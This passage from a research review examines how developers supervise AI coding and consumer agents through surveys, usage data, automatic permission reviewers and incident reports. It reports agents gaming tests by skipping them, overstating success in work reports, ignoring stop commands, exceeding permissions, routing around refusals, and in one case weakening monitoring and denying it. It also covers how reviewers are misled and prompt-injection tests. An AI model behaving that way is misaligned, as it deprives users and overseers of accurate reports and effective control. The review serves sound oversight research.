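| Park and colleagues | 19 developers in 90-minute sessions; 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments | Threads from May–August 2026 | University forums and developer communities in South Korea, LinkedIn |
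| Wu and colleagues | 203 survey respondents in 25 countries, 64% in the US | August–September 2026 | LinkedIn posts and referrals (124), the survey platform Prolific (79) |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions | Interviews June–August 2026 | Professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social media |

All four studies recruited people who already used agents, so developers who tried them and gave up are missing. Many participants were also experienced programmers, who should find a coding agent easier to supervise than most people would.

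### Before, during and after the agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four kinds of oversight work. "A priori control" means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete. "Co-planning" means drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the task into small pieces. The other two are monitoring the agent in real time and reviewing its output afterwards. This division partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after the agent's work.

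The interviewees planned and reviewed a good deal but seldom watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. In production software, they usually delegated tasks that took the agent a minute or less, so there was little to watch. They noticed problems from rough cues, such as an unusually long run. Intervening didn't always help, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

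The surveys from a year later suggest more active supervision. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. A person could give both answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' sessions treated "waiting" as a separate stage from monitoring and alternated between the two. While waiting, one participant watched YouTube and some supervised other agents.

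Park and colleagues started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the experience. With coding agents, planning and teaching merge because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the instruction, and reviewing the finished work becomes a separate stage. Learning also changes, because developers often record lessons in files that the agent will read next time. This helps the agent, but developers may not remember the lessons they record this way.

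More developers report intervening to correct a misunderstanding than to stop a risky command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

Planning should prevent some of these misunderstandings, but Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to know how much detail an agent needs. They also found reviewing laborious, because they understood the agent's code less well than their own and felt they had to check everything again after each fix in case the fix had changed something else.

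### Four shortcuts

The interviewees therefore relied on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One developer looked at the plan and the final result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, but fails if the agent departs from the plan.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways their users did not expect. In 763 of these reports (11.5%), the agent had strayed from the expected course, for example from a plan the user had approved. People post about trouble more than about routine success, so this figure can't show how often agents depart from their plans.

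Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code at all. Several interviewees acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests, which the agent may have written. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people did not fix most of the defects that the supplied tests had missed. Agents can also game the tests. When one Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, it marked them to be skipped. Developers may take this shortcut less often than the interviews suggest, since only 38% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they relied on automated tests to review an agent's code.

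Developers also skimmed the names of new functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function. It is less useful when the summary is wrong, and 41% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

The riskiest shortcut seems to have been trusting the agent on subjects the developer didn't know well. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line, "and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and someone new to the subject can't easily judge whether they do.

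Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is convincing for low-stakes work, and the interviewees adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But the interviews provide no evidence of what problems the shortcuts caused.

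### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Reviewing code does not reveal everything an agent did to produce it. An agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by opening a file, without leaving a trace in the finished program. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the same people both how they review code and how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of these people, 64% said they often did this for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

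| Respondents | Number | Often approve at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 105 | 61% |
| Review code less carefully | 97 | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice | 147 | 70% |
| Know of none | 46 | 43% |

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study that observed 13 experienced developers, found that they plan and supervise closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that this control may not extend beyond the code. The difference in how often careful and less careful code reviewers approved actions without scrutiny was small enough to be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without scrutiny.

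Developers who gave agents more autonomy often also approved more of their work without close review, although the correlations were weak to moderate. The survey found no sign that these developers compensated with closer checks or stronger safeguards. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, compared with 2% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions rather than leave them to individual habit.

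The result for people who knew about incidents is the most surprising. It persisted after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't show that learning about risks makes people careless. Developers who do more varied work with agents may hear of more incidents and also face more prompts. Some may approve quickly because they plan to watch the agent and interrupt it, which Wu and colleagues suggest testing.

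Approving without close review can also be sensible, for instance when the command is familiar and harmless. The survey had no question about which actions people had already allowed through standing permissions. Someone who has pre-approved the safe commands is prompted only for the doubtful ones, so approving quickly is riskier for them than for someone who is prompted for every command.

Salerno and colleagues offer some explanations for hasty approvals. About a third of their respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another described not reading anything when they had three hours to deliver something. Still, 77% of respondents said they took more care when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

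A refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, a traveller who refuses to let an agent cancel a booking on the website probably doesn't want it to email the hotel to cancel instead.

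### Less work, but demanding work

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The activities most often rated this way were:

- understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%)
- keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%)
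- dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%)

Of the respondents, 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was weakly correlated with finding approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1), but a survey done at one time can't show which came first. These answers fit the argument by Mitchell and colleagues that overseeing agents overloads people, but they don't show whether developers lose skills over the longer term.

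Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability. Developers also asked to see what the agent was doing and why (35%), to limit what it could do or access (34%), or to be able to contain or undo its mistakes (19%). At least one of these three came up in 59% of answers, so better models alone would not satisfy many of these developers.

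Developers don't always use the oversight they ask for. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% wanted lasting records of what agents had done, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions. The samples differ, and some products may make such records hard to keep. Even so, many logs would probably go unread, since 42% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning for lack of time, from fatigue or because there is too much information.

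### Handing supervision to other agents

Some developers respond to this load by having agents supervise each other. Park and colleagues found several examples on Reddit. One developer assigned agents to detect when another agent got stuck. Others have one agent review another's code and return it for correction until the reviewer finds no more problems. Some choose reviewing agents from different AI companies, expecting them to miss different problems. Others run separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single broad review tends to produce generic advice.

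Developers also use hooks, which are programs that run automatically at set points, such as testing the code after every edit. A model may stop following a written instruction as the conversation grows, but a hook still runs. Hooks are therefore more dependable than a reviewing agent, though they can check only what their authors thought of.

In other cases, agents do the routine checks and the developer reviews what remains. One person built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex. It freezes if anything unusual happens and alerts its creator. As in Turan's model of selective review, this saves attention but depends on the software detecting what needs it.

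Developers also keep some work for themselves. They make small edits by hand when explaining the change would take longer. Some write code themselves to preserve their understanding of the program. One still writes the difficult architectural parts, and another periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Others keep a document describing what each feature should do, or read along while the agent works. These habits are sensible given Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't practise, although Park and colleagues did not test whether the habits work.

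The Reddit threads probably make elaborate supervision arrangements look more common than they are. Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, which favours enthusiasts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12% said they relied on another AI tool to review an agent's code. Salerno and colleagues found that 39% used another tool or agent to check an agent's work, but some of those respondents may have used ordinary software rather than AI.

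### What self-reports leave out

Developers can describe a shortcut, but not the errors it let through that they never noticed. People's accounts of failures they did notice can also be incomplete, as Mittal and colleagues found. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 73 frequent users of agents from inside and outside their own organisation, 45% of them software engineers and 32% researchers. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only half described a specific failure of the kind the study was about. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types of failure that the team had identified on Reddit.

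The participants then read short scenarios, and each of the 23 types of failure was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Participants tended to rate the most serious types of failure as the hardest to notice. Some of these ratings came from people who had only imagined the failure, so the ratings show what users expect more than what they detect.

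Answers also depend on the question. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. Online surveys can also attract careless and fake answers. Wu and colleagues rejected 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 completed implausibly fast. Reassuringly, their main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels.

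Park and colleagues avoided some of these problems by watching people work, but they studied how participants organised supervision, not how many errors participants caught. To find out whether shortcuts let errors through, researchers could record how developers reviewed each change and then look for defects that surfaced later. They would need to account for how much the code matters, since people take more shortcuts on less important code. A log of approvals would not be enough because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether someone considered a change before approving it.

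### Work that is harder to test than code

Programmers can run tests, compare versions and restore earlier ones. Few other professions have equivalents for all of these. Park and colleagues think their stages of supervision could apply to other work, but they expect reviewing a design, for instance, to rely more on human judgement. People outside programming often couldn't use the shortcut of trusting passing tests. The other three shortcuts don't require tests, so people could easily adopt them in law or research, where mistakes may be harder to detect afterwards.

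The available studies of other professions are smaller or less directly comparable. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers thought aloud as they used AI tools for early-stage research. Eleven found they had to keep re-establishing trust by checking the output. They also struggled to decide how far to trust answers that were accurate but shallow, a problem no automated test would flag.

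In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), scientists used an agent to help analyse complex data. They were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. Developers similarly want agents they can observe and limit. The agent still needed human approval to act on the real computing system. However, willingness to rely on an agent does not show that people notice its errors, and citations help only when people check them.

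Lawyers have less freedom than developers to skip checks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an analysis of lawyers' professional duties, concludes that they cannot rely on an AI tool without verification or review. If checking takes a lot of work, a lawyer can turn down the task, do without the tool, use it only for parts that are easy to verify, or redo the work. They may also check what they can and accept the remaining risk, though this could leave them liable. Developers who approve code they don't fully understand accept a similar risk, but they usually don't have to certify the code.

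Cybersecurity is a closer parallel because analysts work through a stream of alerts under time pressure. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts, most of them students, used an AI companion on live cases. Fieldwork this long can track how habits change, unlike a single interview. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on investigations that use public information, reports little testing of whether analysts catch an agent's errors. The only directly relevant evidence in the review was a small test in which expert reviewers judged deceptive threat reports to be genuine as often as authentic ones.

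## Usage data on approvals, interruptions and automatic reviewers

Developers' accounts of how they supervise agents may not match what they do, but the software can record every approval and interruption. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study drew on two sets of such records. The first came from Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of them were software work. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. Those agents did more varied work, but Anthropic could not tell which calls belonged to the same task.

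In the table, a turn is the stretch of work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action run without approval | Claude Code | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | Claude Code | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% among more experienced users |
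| Tool calls with some human involvement | Customers' agents | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones, 73% overall |
| Tool calls that were irreversible | Customers' agents | 0.8% |

These figures come from one provider, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls even in the more varied source. Claude assigned the labels for human involvement and irreversibility, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that someone had written. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, some customers may review an agent's work later in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

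The 0.8% is a share of individual tool calls, and a task can involve many, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be higher. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to around 10 actions. If 0.8% of those roughly 40 actions were irreversible, there would be about one irreversible action for every three sessions. The true rate in Claude Code is probably lower, since programmers can undo most edits.

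### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance. As they gain experience, they switch to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The same figures fit other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may be doing harder tasks, which need more human input. Its default settings also steered new users towards approving each action. People who stop checking actions beforehand may also let more mistakes start, then have to interrupt the agent to correct them. Interruptions would then rise even if these users caught fewer mistakes overall.

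Users interrupted agents for a mix of reasons, and many interruptions had little to do with catching a mistake. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).

Anthropic's later study allows a rough test of the harder-tasks explanation. Claude rated how well users seemed to know the subject of their task. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12, and longer turns give users more opportunities to interrupt. If new users of Claude Code resembled the novices and experienced users resembled the experts, interruptions would fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133, even though they would be more common per turn. This comparison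 is only illustrative, because knowing a subject differs from being used to Claude Code, and novices and experts also choose different kinds of tasks, which explains part of the gap between them. But it shows that the interruption rate per turn can rise without users watching more closely.

The later study also found that users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. This is a sensible way to get work done, but it raises a concern for oversight because an agent can delete a database by running the wrong command.

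*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from outside Anthropic, analysed nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and the rate was stable over time. They pushed back after the agent had finished in about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These developers therefore supervised mainly by reacting to results. Their interruption rates were similar whether the agent had written all, some or none of the code they kept, which suggests that those who delegated more did not monitor the agent more closely.

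Anthropic reported that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but in the data Baumann and colleagues analysed, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The studies may have counted different things, since Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes offering a choice of approaches and requesting passwords. The developers in the public dataset were also early adopters who volunteered their logs. Still, the lower figure is a reason not to rely on the agent to raise its own doubts, and it is consistent with the experiment in which agents seldom asked about missing instructions.

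*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes, across 20,574 sessions, in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. About 90% created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust rather than causing irreversible damage, which fits Anthropic's finding that irreversible actions are rare. Only 9% of the episodes ended in a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly. The study could not count mistakes that nobody noticed or that developers fixed themselves without comment.

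### What a high approval rate can show

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the software that Anthropic built to replace most of those prompts. An approval rate depends on three things at once:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*) + *h* × *m*

Here *h* is the share of requested actions that are harmful, *f* is the reviewer's false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions they refuse), and *m* is their miss rate (the share of harmful actions they approve). Reviewers with very different values of *f* and *m* can produce the same 93%.

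| Per 1,000 prompts | Harmful actions | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 70 | 70 | 0 | 93% |
| Careless reviewer | 10 | 1 | 69 | 93% |

A careless reviewer might refuse harmless commands for ordinary reasons, such as preferring to run them later. Nobody can tell a careless reviewer from a careful one without knowing how many of the requests were harmful.

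Data from OpenAI also show that a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested the automatic reviewer in Codex. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which is higher than the average person's approval rate, but refused 90.3% of invented requests in which an agent overstepped its task.

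Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a higher approval rate of 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and suggests that many people approve individual permission requests by reflex. The contrast shows that users are willing to refuse. However, a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision, whereas a request to list the files in a folder offers much less to disagree with.

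An experiment described in the same article provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

This is much closer to ordinary use than the earlier experiments, in which a third or half of the requests were unsafe and people using conventional prompts refused about half of the unsafe ones. The lower figure here fits the expectation that people catch a smaller share of dangers when they are rare, although the studies also differed in participants, tasks and commands.

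Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the first direct evidence of approval fatigue with agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. More than four fifths of the testers who saw their dangerous command early missed the danger, before fatigue had much time to develop, so shorter sessions would have prevented only a minority of the misses. Turan's model, by contrast, assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

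Developers may refuse dangerous commands more often on their own computers than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of prompts for various reasons, so some of the 5% who refused the dangerous command late in a session may not have recognised it as dangerous.

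### How automatic reviewers decide

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. An automatic reviewer therefore replaces very little human review for many users.

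Anthropic's version, auto mode, allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing them inside the current project. A model reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions that a third party has planted in a web page or file out of the reviewer's input. A separate check scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent about them. Auto mode also suspends standing permissions broad enough to bypass the reviewer.

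The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. In March 2026 Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions |
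|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. If an agent took 10,000 actions, 10 of them overeager, the complete system would stop about 8 of those 10 and also block about 40 harmless actions. A blocked action doesn't normally interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

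The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic did not measure a human miss rate on these 52 actions, and the set could not provide a fair one, since some were selected because a person had refused them.

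In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The hotel task would raise the same question of consent. Anthropic says auto mode should block, for example, an agent that is told to "cancel my job" and tries to delete the job with the most similar name. Applied to hotels, that rule could block the cancellation whether the agent had picked the right booking or the wrong one, because the traveller never said which one they meant. The reviewer doesn't see the confirmation emails, so it can detect that the agent is guessing but not whether the guess is correct.

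Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode was much safer than no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August experiment compared auto mode with the testers on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals imply the following overlap.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
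| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed the approval of both auto mode and the tester, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person who clicks through every prompt adds very little protection to a reviewer of this quality. But people might look harder at a few requests that a reviewer has singled out than at one prompt among dozens, and someone who owns the code knows things that neither the tester nor the reviewer knew.

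Anthropic supports this with data from real use, which are harder to interpret. It had a model grade the severity of any unrequested harm in flagged sessions from May and June 2026, which its safety systems had selected. Harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in one mode, which would make the percentages differ even if harm were equally common in both.

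Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the company's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so the result is probably due more to the models than to the reviewer. Willison (2026), a programmer, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. However, he notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands in the August experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was an early outside test of auto mode that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

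In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar reviewer from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The reviewer is a small model that can open project files before it decides, because the safety of a command that runs a program can depend on what the program contains. They tuned it on 6,122 labelled actions from the work of Cursor's own developers and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones where its decisions varied, which usually meant that its instructions were unclear.

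| Reviewer | Actions blocked | Interruptions that remain | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | Not published as a rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions; 11% of 1,053 planted commands |
| Codex Auto-review | 7 of 720 actions reviewed | 3 in 10,000 actions | About 10% of invented overeager actions |
| Cursor Auto-review | About 4% of actions reviewed | At least one in about 7% of chats | Not published |

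These rows can't be used to rank the products. The Codex figures come from a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Cursor's 4% likewise excludes actions already covered by its sandbox or a list of allowed commands. A reviewer that receives only the doubtful actions is likely to block a larger share than one that checks every action. Gomes and McPeak compare their result with the roughly 40% of actions that had earlier been blocked for some business customers, which shows that the reviewer is less obstructive but not that it is safer. Without a miss rate, a low number of blocks could reflect either good judgement or leniency, as could a high approval rate from a human reviewer.

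The companies acknowledge that these reviewers can fail. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Even so, automatic reviewers have quickly become the norm. Cursor's is the default for new users, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's February figures therefore describe people who began with a prompt for each action, which is no longer how new users start.

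### What agents report about their own work

An automatic reviewer judges an agent's actions, not its later account of them, and Anthropic's reviewer doesn't read the agent's messages at all. A person who no longer approves each action depends more on the agent's final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues measured how far such reports can be trusted.

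The researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' public dataset and took one report of work from each session where possible, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. The absence of a test was not enough on its own to make a claim unfaithful.

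Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. To see what kinds of claims these were, the researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place |
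| Misreported observations | 13% | The agent counted 14 outstanding tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on the old one |

A few claims belong to more than one type. Every case began with a user's objection, so the table includes only problems that people noticed, and subtler types may be underrepresented.

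A wrong count of outstanding tasks is enough to put a report in the 37%, so the figure is not the rate at which agents deceive people about something important. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, applied a much stricter test to the same public dataset. It looked for severe overselling, in which the agent misled the user blatantly or with serious consequences, and found it in 1.8% of sessions. The two studies count different units, but the stricter threshold probably explains most of the gap. Yang and colleagues say that their figure describes the reports they sampled and is not an estimate for the whole dataset. It may not apply to private company code either.

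Even minor errors of this kind make later review harder because they usually accompany real work. In the example of the misdirected changes, the tests had passed and the agent had sent the changes somewhere. A reviewer who confirmed those two facts might have stopped there, which is the same mistake some programmers made in the experiment on hidden defects.

Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely, not just when something seems suspicious, and concentrating on the claims that determine whether someone accepts or deploys the work. It helps to ask what a piece of evidence establishes, and for which version of the work. The traveller who reads "duplicate booking cancelled" can check the booking site to see whether one reservation with two beds remains, which a more careful reading of the agent's account would not reveal.

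A false claim discovered late also takes time to sort out. In the cases that began with a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages about the problem (median 3), and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools (median 5.6). The averages are higher than the medians because of a few difficult cases. The agent spent some of that time finishing the work, which it would have had to do anyway.

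Software can do part of the checking. The researchers built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records and looks for the types of error in the table. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. These results support the argument that an agent's tool records can expose false claims about its work, but nobody has yet tested whether the detector's warnings lead people to make better decisions.

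A person may not review an agent's work before others start to depend on it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of changes submitted by agents and accepted into established software projects in May and early June 2026. In 44% of cases, the project's page showed no review by a person other than the author. The sample is small, and somebody may have checked the code elsewhere, such as on their own computer before submitting it. But if reviewers read only the agent's summary, their reviews may be getting less reliable even as the code improves. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of problems while the overall rate of problems fell.

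## Incidents in which supervision was in place and failed

Surveys and usage data describe supervision across many people, but they rarely show how a particular failure looked to the person supervising the agent. Users, reporters and companies have documented five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to show this. Some form of supervision was in place in each incident, but it failed in one or more of four ways: the agent had broader permission than the user understood, nothing enforced an instruction, a stop command had no effect, or the agent's report was false.

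| Case | Supervision in place | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse, September 2026 | A permission request, an automatic reviewer and an activity log | The permission covered more than the user understood |
| Amazon, December 2025 | A coding agent that asks before acting by default | An engineer's permissions were broader than expected, by Amazon's account |
| Replit, July 2025 | A written ban on changes | Nothing enforced the ban, and the agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible |
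| OpenClaw, February 2026 | An instruction to wait for approval, and a person watching | The agent lost the instruction and continued after stop messages |
| OpenAI, disclosed October 2026 | Automatic monitoring | Two agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and one denied doing so |

### Permissions broader than the user understood

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day, including one for a keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. Muse prepared a message template that included his pickup address. Robb could let it send messages once or always, and he chose "allow always". He thought Muse would still check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Instead,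 Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer, as Robb explained in Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. A buyer arranged to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 pm and reached the building at about 9:15. Robb was out and knew nothing about the appointment. At 9:27 the buyer received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he left, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and only then told Robb what had happened.

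Robb could have stopped the sale at any point before the buyer set out, since the conversation was in his own Marketplace account. But he had misunderstood one permission and expected Muse to ask him first, so he had no reason to check the conversation or the activity log. Muse's automatic reviewer, the Sentinel, probably couldn't help either, since "allow always" had already authorised the messages.

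Robb first said he had never agreed to share his address, but accepted that he had after he and Meta went through the records together. David Singleton, a Meta executive, wrote that they had confirmed "no breach of privacy controls". In WBOI's *Meta's Muse*, the transcript of an NPR broadcast, Robb says he did give Muse control of his Marketplace account but still considers it a breach of his privacy that it didn't confirm with him.

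Both positions are reasonable. The controls apparently worked as Meta had designed them, but the design let a single click cover very different messages. Meta lists sending messages among the sensitive actions that need permission, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. But a permission to send messages doesn't distinguish telling a buyer that a keyboard is still for sale from telling him where the seller lives. This is the gap between operations and outcomes that Huang describes.

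Robb says Meta promised to explain the permission's scope more clearly. He also suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse", so the buyer would have known that the message saying someone was home came from software, not the seller. The two men later reconciled, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

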